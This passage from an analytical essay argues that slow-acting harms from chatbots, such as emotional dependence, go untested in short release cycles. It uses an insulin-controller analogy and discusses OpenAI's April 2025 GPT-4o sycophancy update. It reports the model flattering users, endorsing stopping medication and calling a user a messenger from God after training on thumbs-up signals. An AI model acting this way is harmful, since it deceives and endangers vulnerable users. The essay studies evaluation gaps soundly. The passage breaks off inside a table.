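This argument is strong because none of these reasons has to do with how bad the harm is. A harm could be severe, common and preventable, and still get less attention than other harms for all three reasons.

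The argument also weakens the claim that effort should go where tests give clear answers. Clear answers make work on a hazard more productive, and a team should take that into account. But a team that works only on what it can already measure will never develop the measures it lacks. HbA1c is useful to an insulin company because researchers spent years linking it to later disease.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies a similar idea to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. It calls the conventional view "decisive" because that view expects a sudden event caused by a superintelligent system. The philosopher Toby Ord explicitly holds the decisive view, and excludes combinations of events that are bad only when added together. On Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" view, smaller harms usually treated as ethical or social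 policy issues could build up until they pass a critical threshold.

If harms that accumulate slowly could end as badly as a sudden event, severity alone can't justify putting sudden events first. The accumulative path would meet OpenAI's fifth criterion, since nobody could remedy the result. It would be less likely to meet the first two, which require a causal path that someone can describe and a test that tracks it.

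### What the thesis does not claim

Li and colleagues argue that a developer cannot conclude that a chatbot is safe to use every day just because no sampled answer was unacceptable. This point is narrow and hard to dispute. They do not claim that slow harms are as severe as existential threats, and they do not assume that repeated use of AI is harmful. Repetition also helps people learn, and good advice is supposed to change what they do.

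The cited studies are inconclusive. Over three weeks of repeated use, a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact. A four-week experiment found no significant effects from the assigned types of chatbot use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the amount of use was not randomised, so the extra use may not have caused them. Another study found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness over a week of use.

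Li and colleagues also don't measure how much effort developers spend on each kind of risk, so they argue that the neglect exists but don't show it. Low visibility is a poor reason to rule out a harm, but it isn't evidence that the harm exists.

OpenAI doesn't require evidence of past harm before guarding against weapons. In a note on threat models, it accepts that it may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". This is sensible, because waiting for the first AI-assisted pandemic would be absurd. But it means that even someone who defends OpenAI's rule by saying that effort should follow evidence can't ignore a slow harm just because, by itself, it has no recorded victims.

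### Reversibility, numbers and being noticed in time

Both sides can agree on a rough formula for the harm that a hazard will do after release:

remaining harm = *N* × *p* × *s* × (1 − *d* × *r*)

Here *N* is the number of people exposed, *p* is the chance that each would be harmed if nobody stepped in, and *s* is the severity of that harm. *d* is the chance that someone notices in time, and *r* is the share of the harm that a correction would then prevent.

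For a sudden fatal overdose, *d* × *r* is close to zero, so nearly all the harm remains. This is the argument for putting immediate, severe harms first. A slow harm should be given less weight because people can still correct it.

But the discount is a product, so it is small if either factor is small. If *d* and *r* are both 0.9, only 19% of the harm remains. If *r* stays at 0.9 and *d* falls to 0.1, 91% remains. A treatable harm that usually goes unnoticed therefore does almost as much damage as an untreatable one. OpenAI's fifth criterion covers whether a remedy is feasible, which is *r*, but not *d*.

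### The insulin controller

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100,000 people use the controller for ten years. Without further safeguards, a dosing fault would kill one in 10,000 of them, and a slight, steady underdose would cause serious kidney or eye disease in one in 100. Suppose also that a death is 20 times as bad as a case of the disease.

| Hazard | People harmed if nobody steps in | Weight | *d* × *r* | Remaining harm |
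|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose | 10 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Underdosing, clinic checks average glucose | 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.9 | 190 |
| Underdosing, nobody checks | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.9 | 910 |

Without the check, underdosing ranks first by a wide margin. Adding the check reduces the total by 720 and puts the overdose narrowly first. That reduction is more than three times what a perfect safeguard against overdoses could achieve, and the check needs only one more line in a report the clinic already receives.

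So a team should choose its next piece of work by what that work would prevent, which won't always mean working on the most frightening hazard. The team should still refuse to release a controller that fails its overdose tests, since nobody can correct an overdose afterwards. But the overdose work is never really finished, so the team shouldn't wait for it before adding the average to the report.

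A worse problem with strict priority in this device is that one dose of insulin affects both hazards. If the engineers always chose the glucose target that led to the fewest overdoses, they would raise it from 140 mg/dL to 180, then to 220, and keep going until users were at risk of ketoacidosis. In every working controller, engineers have already accepted a little more immediate risk in exchange for less long-term damage.

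### A chatbot

For a chatbot, the comparison depends on which immediate harm the team is considering. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, *N* could be in the millions, and correcting the model would be too late for the victims. Putting that risk first is easy to defend, even at a low probability. The harm from a single answer that encourages a suicide is also immediate and irreversible, but one such death is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The framework prioritizes disasters and doesn't rank immediate harm to one user above slow harm to many.

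A slow harm that affects a tiny fraction of users can still be very serious if there are enough users. If a chatbot had 100 million regular users and long use gravely injured one in 50,000 of them, perhaps by deepening a delusion, 2,000 people would be injured, which is enough to count as "thousands".

Almost no study could detect this. As a rule of thumb, when a study finds no cases, the highest rate it leaves possible at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of people observed. To rule out a rate of one in 50,000, researchers would have to follow 150,000 users and find no cases. A study of 1,000 people with no cases would be compatible with up to 300,000 injuries among the 100 million. It would also miss any harm that took longer to appear than the study lasted.

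The discount is therefore much smaller for the chatbot than for the insulin controller. The chatbot's developer can quickly reverse a bad change to the model, as OpenAI did within days of releasing an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, but this doesn't undo the harm to a user who has already broken with their family. There is also no routine test equivalent to HbA1c, and closer monitoring of users has drawbacks. Li and colleagues warn that looking for harmful patterns can require sensitive conversation histories, and that safety must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance.

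OpenAI does some work on this outside the Preparedness Framework. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health. More than 170 mental health experts helped with an update that, by OpenAI's count, reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. Giving fewer bad replies to people in distress is worthwhile, but the figure measures only the model's replies. Li and colleagues object that acceptable replies don't show how months of use affect a person.

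However, *p* is far less certain for the chatbot than for the controller. Doctors know that years of high glucose cause disease, but nobody yet knows whether years of talking to a chatbot are harmful, harmless or good for most users. That is a reason to gather better evidence before restricting everyone's use, since restrictions would also hurt people the chatbot helps.

One objection is that such research is expensive and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues answer that the evidence should fit the product's role, so a tool for one isolated task needs much less of it than a permanent personal adviser. This seems right, and it also limits how much the research competes with work on weapons and hacking. A study of loneliness needs psychologists and volunteers, few of whom would otherwise be testing models for cyberattack risks.

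OpenAI could address part of the problem in its rewrite by extending the fifth criterion to harms that people are unlikely to notice in time to remedy. Many of these would still fail the second criterion, because people usually can't yet measure a harm they don't notice. Those harms would fit in the Research Categories, where OpenAI has already put nuclear weapons for much the same reason.

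## How do slow-acting risks go untested when a system is developed in short cycles?

In iterative development, a team may have only days or weeks to test each version, and it tends to test what it can finish in that time. As a result, even a careful team can rank a slow-acting hazard near the top of its list, write a requirement for it, and still release version after version without learning whether the product causes the harm.

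### A version lasts less time than the harm takes to appear

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year of launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. Suppose that talking to a chatbot every night makes some people isolated, and that this takes a year to become serious. A user would go through about five versions in that time. Because no one would use a single version for the whole year, a team that evaluates each version separately couldn't observe the harm, however carefully it looks.

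The user's exposure continues across updates, though. If all five versions agree with the user too readily, the user is exposed to that behavior for a year, but the record for each version covers about ten weeks.

Frequent updates also make it hard to find the cause of a slow-acting harm. By the time the harm appears, the developer has replaced the versions that may have contributed to it, and an investigator has to work out which ones the user had and for how long. The insulin controller would have this problem if its manufacturer retrained the predictor every month. Each HbA1c result would cover about three versions, and a clinic that saw a rise couldn't tell which one had caused it.

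### What a one-week trial can rule out

Suppose a developer gives a new version to 10,000 users for a week and finds no cases of a certain harm. The trial covers

10,000 × 7/365 ≈ 192 person-years.

By the rule of thumb used earlier for severe lows, the true rate is at most about 3/192, or 1.6% a year, with 95% confidence. This is already a weak result for a popular product. If 100 million people used it, 1.6 million would be harmed every year at that rate.

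The calculation also assumes that the rate is constant, so that a person is as likely to come to harm in the first week as in the fiftieth. This is reasonable for an overdose caused by a random fault. For a slow-acting hazard it's wrong, and the result then means much less than it seems to. If *h*(*a*) is the rate of harm among people who have used the product for a time *a*, a trial of *N* new users that lasts for a time *T* should produce

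expected cases = *N* × ∫ *h*(*a*) d*a*, integrated from 0 to *T*.

If the harm never appears before a year of use, *h*(*a*) is zero throughout the first year. The integral for a one-week trial is therefore also zero, and multiplying it by a larger *N* still gives zero. The developer would see no cases in the trial whether the product was harmless or would go on to injure half its users.

| Trial with no cases | Person-years | Upper limit if the rate is constant | Person-years after the first year of use | Upper limit for the second year |
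|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 users for a week | 192 | 1.6% a year | 0 | None |
| 522,000 users for a week | 10,000 | 0.03% a year | 0 | None |
| 5,000 users for two years | 10,000 | 0.03% a year | 5,000 | 0.06% a year |

The last two trials have the same number of person-years, but only the two-year trial provides any evidence about the second year.

In practice, the delay before harm is seldom this sharply defined, and a few people may be harmed early. Suppose the rate of harm rises steadily from zero at the start to 2% a year after twelve months, so that about 1% of users are harmed in the first year. A one-week trial of 10,000 people would then produce 0.04 cases on average, compared with 1.9 if the same 1% were spread evenly over the year. The developer could make up the difference with about 52 times as many users. More users can help a little when harm starts early and grows, but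 to interpret the result the developer would have to know how the rate changes over time, which nobody knows for a new product.

Most trials of an update also include people who have used earlier versions for years, and some of them may come to harm during the trial week. Including them does little to reveal slow-acting risks, because the developer is comparing users of the new version with users of the old one. Both groups have had about the same past exposure, so harm from that exposure cancels out in the comparison.

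### Small changes add up

Developers usually compare a new version with the one it replaces. Suppose the insulin manufacturer accepts a new predictor if it raises users' average glucose by no more than 2 mg/dL over the previous one. Ten releases could each pass this test and together raise the average from 140 mg/dL to 160, above the limit of 155 in the earlier requirements.

OpenAI's results for its Instant models, the faster models in ChatGPT, show that the choice of comparison matters. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests in which a simulated user has a long conversation with the model, and a grader checks the model's replies against OpenAI's policies. The table gives the share of replies that broke the policy, which is 100% minus OpenAI's published score.

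| Topic | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 15.8% | 2.4% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3.7% |

OpenAI uses GPT-5.3 Instant as its main baseline and describes GPT-5.5 Instant as "largely comparable" to it. For self-harm, GPT-5.5 Instant's figure of 8.7% is close to the baseline's 7.6%. But it is more than three times the figure for GPT-5.2, though well below the figure for GPT-5.1. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the older scores, which let readers make this longer comparison.

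The apparent decline since GPT-5.2 could be noise. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a score of 8.0% on the self-harm test, not 2.4%. OpenAI warns that such scores vary and that it retests the latest version of each older model. Two measurements of nominally the same model therefore differ by almost as much as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 do. A real decline of one or two points per release would be hard to detect with a test that varies this much.

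Significance tests can miss small declines too. The emotional reliance figure rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. OpenAI reports that this change was not statistically significant, and it may well be due to chance. But if a team releases every version that isn't significantly worse, a small test makes release easier, because only a large decline will reach significance. Researchers who run drug trials often set the largest decline they would accept and then require evidence that the true decline is smaller. A software team could do the same, and could measure the decline from a fixed older version instead of the latest one.

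### Tests come from past failures

When a developer finds a bad reply, it can save the conversation and test every later version on it. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests this way. It bases its Production Benchmarks on cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the test conversations are typically very long and contain bad behaviour from earlier models. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also retested jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help) from previous rounds of testing.

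Adding a test for each past failure is good practice, since old faults do come back. However, the developer can write such a test only if somebody noticed the failure and could reproduce it, and Li and colleagues point out that gradual harms seldom produce failures of this kind. The test suite therefore grows mainly to cover harms that are quick and visible.

### Short trials measure what users like

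Before a full release, many developers run an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. OpenAI compares how often each group clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, which replies people prefer when they see them side by side, and how they use the product.

Some slow-acting hazards make a system score better on these measures. Blauw and colleagues noted that many insulin users prefer their glucose slightly high because they fear lows. If a new controller dosed insulin a little too cautiously, its users would have fewer lows and fewer alarms, and after a week they would probably rate it above the old one. Similarly, a lonely person who spends an extra hour each evening with a chatbot counts as a satisfied user in the first week, even if the habit harms them over the year.

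### Requirements without a quick test don't block a release

A new version must pass every release-blocking test before it is released, so each test has to finish by the release date. If a developer releases a version every ten weeks, it can't use a requirement like "The chatbot must not make regular users more isolated over a year" as a release-blocking test without changing that schedule. The team is more likely to put the requirement on a list of things to monitor or research, where a bad result doesn't oblige anyone to stop a release.

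The usual way to test for a slow-acting risk within a short cycle is to use a surrogate measure such as HbA1c, but somebody has to find one, show that it works and add it to the release process. A team under pressure to ship can postpone each of these steps without breaking any rule.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one such failure. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

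The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and one change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse.

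OpenAI then reviewed the update in several ways:

| Review | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block release | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also replies about suicide and health | OpenAI reports no problem |
| A/B test | Clicks, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
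| Expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Some thought it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | Nothing, because OpenAI did not have one in its release process | None |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but had not specifically asked its expert testers to look for it. Some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model imitates the user, but this research was not yet part of the release process. The company trusted good metrics over a few people's unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

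The thumbs-up clicks contributed to the mistake twice, because they helped train the model and similar clicks then helped approve it. A model trained to please users will do well in a test of whether it pleases users, so the A/B test was a poor check on this change.

OpenAI monitored the release over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. By then, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), user reports included the model supporting one user's decision to stop taking medication and insisting, after an hour of conversation, that another was a messenger from God.

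OpenAI already had a requirement against this behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec had an entire section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic. A quick test was also possible, since Georgetown Law links to two public sets of sycophancy tests. Latency therefore doesn't explain the missing test. OpenAI had not connected its written requirement to anything that could stop a release.

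### How much the GPT-4o case proves

The case is good evidence for three of the mechanisms: users liked the harmful version, the written requirement had no test that could block a release, and changes that seemed fine separately caused problems when combined. It's weaker evidence about slow-acting harm, because people noticed the fault within days. The flattery was obvious in single replies, and ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. With that many users, even a fault that occurs in one reply per million would appear dozens of times a day.

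If OpenAI had spread the same shift over five updates, each making the model slightly more agreeable, the change might have stayed in place. Users would not have seen a sudden difference over one weekend, but they could still have ended up with much the same model.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a milder form of sycophancy did go unmeasured. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the new default model on a sycophancy test where lower is better. More than three months after the rollback, GPT-4o was still nearly three times as sycophantic as its successor by this measure. This suggests that users had for months received a level of flattery that OpenAI could reduce and that drew far less attention than the April update, though it doesn't show that the remaining sycophancy harmed anyone.

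### What OpenAI has tested since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It would also treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was rough measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. Georgetown Law cautioned in July 2025 that the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification.

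OpenAI's system cards show what it has chosen to report since then:

| Date | Model | Sycophancy | Emotional reliance (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 0.052, against 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better) | No benchmark yet |
| October 2025 | Updated GPT-5 Instant | Not reported | 0.976, against 0.507 for the August version |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Not reported | 0.945, against 0.986 for the October version |
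| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Not reported | 0.992, in simulated conversations |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | No section on it | 0.963, in simulated conversations |

OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, so some improvement on a similar test was to be expected. Early A/B tests are more informative because they sampled replies to real users. In those replies, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Later system cards concentrate on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI may still test sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't follow the trend from these documents.

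The emotional reliance test shows how late a test can be introduced. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it wrote that emotional dependence was hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare. By October, OpenAI had a test and ran it on the August model. The model stayed within policy in only about half of the test's deliberately difficult conversations. It stayed within policy 27% of the time on a similar new test, which covered conversations with users who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The scores don't represent ordinary use, but OpenAI didn't know either score when it released the model.

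The test was also still changing. In November, the same August model scored 0.688 for emotional reliance instead of 0.507. Improving a new test is sensible, but it makes small changes between models harder to track across releases.

OpenAI pledged in October 2025 to include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models, and has reported a result for each later Instant model in the table. In September 2026, it tested emotional reliance in GPT-6 Astra under stricter rules for users under 18 and reported an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

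It's less clear whether a bad result would block a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant although its emotional reliance score had fallen slightly since October. A/B tests also suggested a decline, but with low statistical confidence, which OpenAI attributed to the rarity of harmful replies and the small size of the tests. It pointed out that the model still did better than the August version and promised to investigate further. The decision may have been reasonable, but OpenAI gave no pass mark, so a reader can't tell how low the score would have to fall before it held back a model.

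The simulated conversations introduced in March 2026 improve on tests of a single reply because the simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so a problem can develop over a long exchange. But the grader still scores only the model's replies, so these tests can't show whether a real user becomes more dependent on the model.

### Short cycles also repair faults quickly

The GPT-4o case also offers a fair argument for rapid releases. OpenAI restored the old version within five days of starting the release. An update seven weeks after the August version raised the emotional reliance score from 0.507 to 0.976. A company that released one model a year might have left users with both faults for months.

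Some faults also appear only in real use. *Accelerating the Design Phase* (Nouri, 2024) describes an accident in which another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over the pedestrian, slowed down, and then moved forward with the pedestrian underneath, because its software had misjudged where the person was. Investigators found no failed part. The car had followed its design in a situation its designers had not foreseen. Nouri argues that developers of automated driving need to monitor cars in use and quickly correct rare problems before more people are hurt.

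The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the smaller the share of users' exposure that a fast repair can prevent. Users are exposed for the time it takes to notice a fault plus the time it takes to repair it. Suppose people notice a fault in three days. Repairing it in one day instead of six months cuts exposure from about 183 days to four, a reduction of 98%. If the fault takes 18 months to notice, the same faster repair cuts exposure from 24 months to just over 18, a reduction of about a quarter. Short cycles therefore prevent a much larger share of the exposure to immediate hazards than to slow-acting ones, unless someone also shortens the time to notice.

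Developers can keep short cycles if they assess slow-acting hazards on a separate timetable that doesn't restart with each version. Slower releases wouldn't solve the problem, because even a yearly cycle is far too short to observe kidney disease. They would also leave known faults in place for longer.

### Safety work within the cycle

DevOps is a continuous loop of development and operation in which a software team releases a change, watches how it performs and uses what it learns in the next change. Nouri proposes "DevSafeOps" for automated driving, which adds the safety work that car standards require to every pass through the loop. He admits that this slows the loop. Most of the added work comes before release, because a car maker can't rely on customers to find faults in safety features such as brakes.

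Each pass begins with a change impact analysis. Engineers identify which parts of the system a proposed change could affect, and which hazard analyses, requirements and tests they have to revise. The analysis only works if they have kept the links between those documents, which is the purpose of the hazard log.

A change impact analysis might have helped OpenAI in April 2025. If its hazard log had contained "the model repeatedly agrees with a user's false or harmful beliefs", anyone proposing to reward thumbs-up clicks would have had a reason to ask whether people click thumbs up when a model agrees with them. But the analysis would have had to cover the whole update, because OpenAI believes the changes caused the problem in combination. Change impact analysis also can't be used to identify a slow-acting hazard that nobody has entered in the log.

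To save time, Nouri suggests that several companies share an STPA, with each analysing its own part of the car, or that a language model draft the hazard analysis for engineers to review. These approaches could make it practical to repeat the analysis for each release, but they wouldn't make it more likely to include harms that take years to develop. The language models that analysed an infusion pump earlier left such harms out of their lists.

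Car safety standards also allow evidence that suits crashes much better than slow harm. Nouri's example is a validation target of no hazardous behaviour during a set number of hours of testing. A thousand cars can collect 10,000 hours in a day or so, which is reasonable for crashes because each hour on the road is a new chance to crash. But the hours are interchangeable only if the rate of harm is constant, as in the one-week trial. If a harm depends on how long one person has used the product, 10,000 hours spread across a thousand people can't replace 10,000 hours of use by one person.

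The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, treats repeated change as normal. It has clauses on iterative development, collecting data from vehicles in use, and retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying a model. It also has a clause on "continual, periodic re-evaluation" of the safety argument. Periodic review is probably the most useful of these for slow-acting hazards, because a review every six months could combine evidence from all the versions people had used, whereas a review for each release tends to concentrate on the newest one.

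### Predetermined change control plans

FDA's predetermined change control plans offer a more direct way to control drift. A manufacturer that expects to keep changing its device submits a plan when it first applies for authorisation. The plan must describe the changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

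In its guidance on these plans, FDA recommends that the assessment compare the device after each change with the device before any of the changes, and describe the combined effect of all the changes. A manufacturer that did this properly would notice if ten small changes had added up to a large one.

For the insulin controller, the manufacturer might plan to retrain the glucose predictor every three months. The plan could require each new predictor to pass the overdose tests and meet two limits for mild underdosing. Over 14 days of use by a small group, the forecasts must not average more than 5 mg/dL below the readings that followed them, and average glucose must not be more than 2 mg/dL higher than with the *originally authorised* version. Ten releases could then raise average glucose by 2 mg/dL, compared with 20 mg/dL under the earlier rule.

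The figures are illustrative, and a 14-day trial can measure a difference of 2 mg/dL only if the group is large enough. The plan works for the controller without waiting for kidney disease to develop because average glucose changes within days and doctors know that it predicts the damage years later. A chatbot developer could voluntarily adopt the same rules, including a fixed reference version and a limit on the total change, but would first need a measure that predicts how years of conversation affect a person.

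## How can a slow-acting harm be specified and tested?

An engineer can easily check the 20-minute rule for lost sensor signals by cutting the signal and watching the pump. Kidney disease develops too slowly to observe during a test, so a requirement for a slow-acting harm like this needs a surrogate measure. It also has to specify whom to measure, for how long, and what happens if the result is bad. The full requirement has six parts, shown here for the insulin controller and for a chatbot. The limits and the chatbot's eight-week period are illustrative.

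| Part | Insulin controller | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Eye, kidney and nerve damage from years of high glucose | Isolation and distress from growing dependence on the chatbot |
| Exposed group | Adults with type 1 diabetes who use automated dosing every day | Adults who talk to the chatbot at least five days a week |
| Surrogate measure | HbA1c | Questionnaire score for emotional dependence, from 1 to 5 |
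| Limit | On average, at most 0.3 percentage points higher than with the originally authorised version | On average, at most 0.1 points higher than with a fixed older version |
| Time window | Three months | Eight weeks |
| Action if the version exceeds the limit | Stop the release, restore the older version and tell users' clinics | Stop the release and restore the older version |

A requirement is easier to pass when part of it is missing. Suppose the chatbot's developer also counted people who open it once a month, and only one participant in ten used it daily. If the daily users' scores rose by half a point and nobody else's changed, the average would rise by 0.05 and the version would pass. The time window matters for the insulin controller because HbA1c reflects about 90 days of glucose, so a test after one month would partly measure the previous controller.

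A version should pass only if the trial rules out a rise larger than the limit. This takes more people than simply failing to find a rise. With two equal groups, one on each version, the number needed in each is about

*n* = 2*σ*² × (1.96 + 1.28)² / *δ*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation (how much the measure varies between people) and *δ* is the limit. The two constants give a version exactly at the limit a 2.5% chance of passing, and a version no different from the old one a 90% chance.

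*Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of young people with type 1 diabetes in which HbA1c had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. At that standard deviation, the insulin trial would need about 150 people per group if the limit were 0.3 percentage points. It would need about 2,700 per group if the limit were 0.07, which corresponds to an average glucose difference of about 2 mg/dL.

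The dependence score comes from a questionnaire that Fang, Liu and colleagues used in a four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). Scores in that trial had a standard deviation of 0.73, so the proposed chatbot trial would need about 1,120 people per group. But the average can barely change even when a few people become much more dependent. If 5% of users scored above 3 with the old version, ruling out a rise to 6% would take about 10,000 people per group.

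### Why HbA1c is the better surrogate

A surrogate is good only if a treatment that changes it also changes the later harm. Correlation between the two is not enough, and researchers need long trials to show that the treatment affects both.

Trial evidence supports using HbA1c in a requirement about slow-acting harm. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (1993) randomly assigned 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes to intensive or conventional insulin treatment and followed them for an average of six and a half years. HbA1c was about 7% with intensive treatment and 9% with conventional. Intensive treatment reduced the risk of developing eye disease by 76% among people who had none at the start. It also roughly tripled the rate of severe low blood sugar, so a controller that meets the HbA1c requirement still has to pass its overdose tests.

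Lower HbA1c predicts less eye and kidney disease, but pushing this surrogate as low as possible does not necessarily help people live longer. In the ACCORD trial, reported in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (2008), doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6% and stopped the intensive treatment early because more patients were dying on it than on standard treatment.

No comparable trial exists for a dependence score. Fang and colleagues' questionnaire covers needing the chatbot and feeling distressed when separated from it. Nobody has followed people with high scores for years, or shown that lowering the scores prevents harm.

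The short-term results also differ by measure. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. A developer who used dependence as the surrogate would therefore have preferred personal conversations, despite the greater loneliness.

Part of the difficulty is that the harm is poorly defined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) points out that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make drug harms countable. A doctor can confirm liver damage with a blood test and count the case. The paper is about AI catastrophes, but harm from chatbots is also hard to count, because two psychologists might disagree about whether a particular user has been harmed.

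A questionnaire also depends on what people notice about themselves. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues argue in *Affective AI Safety* (2026) that long use of an AI system could reshape a person's emotional responses while those responses still felt like the person's own. Someone changed in this way could sincerely report no problem. The argument is philosophical and doesn't show how often such changes happen, but it is a good reason to include a measure other than self-report, such as how often people see their friends.

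### Thirty simulated days with an AI companion

The quickest way to test a long relationship is to simulate the user. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to play children, teenagers and young adults who talk to an AI companion for up to seven turns a day over 30 simulated days.

The simulated user has a memory and a psychological state. At the end of each day, one model summarises the conversation, and the next day's models receive the three most relevant summaries. The psychological state consists of variables such as separation anxiety, each scored from 0 to 1, which another model changes by at most 0.2 a day. The new state affects what the user says and which events happen next.

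GPT-4.1 scores each day's conversation from 0, for replies that actively deceive or endanger the user, to 4, for safe replies that also guide the user well. If a day scores 0 or 1, GPT-4.1 also identifies the earlier reply that started the problem and takes a point off the score for the day of that reply. For example, a friendly answer on day 2 can lose a point because it led to a low score on day 5.

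Shen and colleagues tested six companion models on 24 kinds of risk, six for each of four age groups, with users at three levels of vulnerability. This gave 432 simulated relationships. They then counted how many still had an average score at or above their score on the first day:

| Model | Share at or above the first-day score on day 30 | The same share, averaged over the month |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.5% | 48.0% |
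| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 55.6% | 60.7% |

By either figure, a one-day test would be most misleading for MiniMax-M2.5. GPT-5 is second from the top of the table, yet it had the highest average safety score of the six models. Its scores started high and often fell slightly.

The age groups differed in a similar way. Averaged over the month, the share was lowest for adolescents aged 14 to 18, at 51.3%, and highest for adults aged 19 to 29, at 56.1%. But the young adults had the lowest average safety score, about 2.64 against 3.17 for adolescents. The young adults' conversations were often poor from the beginning, so a short test would have found the problem. Among adolescents, scores fell most often on crisis response, where only 28% of relationships kept their first-day score.

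The low-vulnerability users' share fell more slowly than that of the other two groups but was the lowest of the three by day 30. Shen and colleagues suggest that obvious signs of distress trigger a model's safeguards, while a weakness may take weeks to appear with an apparently healthy user.

However, the measure exaggerates decline. Suppose a model never gets worse, but scores 4 on a random 90% of days and 3 on the rest. A relationship that starts with a 4 falls below its first-day score after a single 3, and it can't recover because no day can score more than 4. By day 30, only about 14% of relationships would be at or above their first-day score. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that a model is getting worse, and the average score for each day would be a better guide.

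Another problem with the age comparison is that the groups differed in more than age. GPT-4o played the youngest children and the young adults, Qwen-Max played the older children, and Llama 4 Maverick played the adolescents. Each age group also had its own companion character. The adolescents' results could reflect the model that played them or the character instead of their age. With 108 relationships per group, a gap of five percentage points could also easily be due to chance.

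Shen and colleagues checked the judge against three human experts on 100 conversations and found substantial agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect). Experts also helped choose the actors for the simulated users by how well they imitated each age group. But a convincing imitation of a lonely 15-year-old isn't evidence that real 15-year-olds would react the same way over a month. A model sets how much more anxious or attached the simulated user becomes, so that part of the result is an assumption.

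The simulation is more useful for testing the companion. It can show that a model which refuses to be someone's only friend on day 1 agrees on day 20, after a long shared history. A developer can run the simulation before every release without exposing a child to the model. The chatbot requirement concerns what happens to the user, so the developer needs human participants to test it.

### Trials with people

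Three randomised trials, with about 3,600 people in total, ran for two to four weeks each. Fang and colleagues varied how people talked to ChatGPT. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Zhao, Wang and colleagues took AI assistants away from people who already used ChatGPT (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026).

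| Trial | People | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Four weeks | Heavier users became more dependent, but nobody assigned the amount of use |
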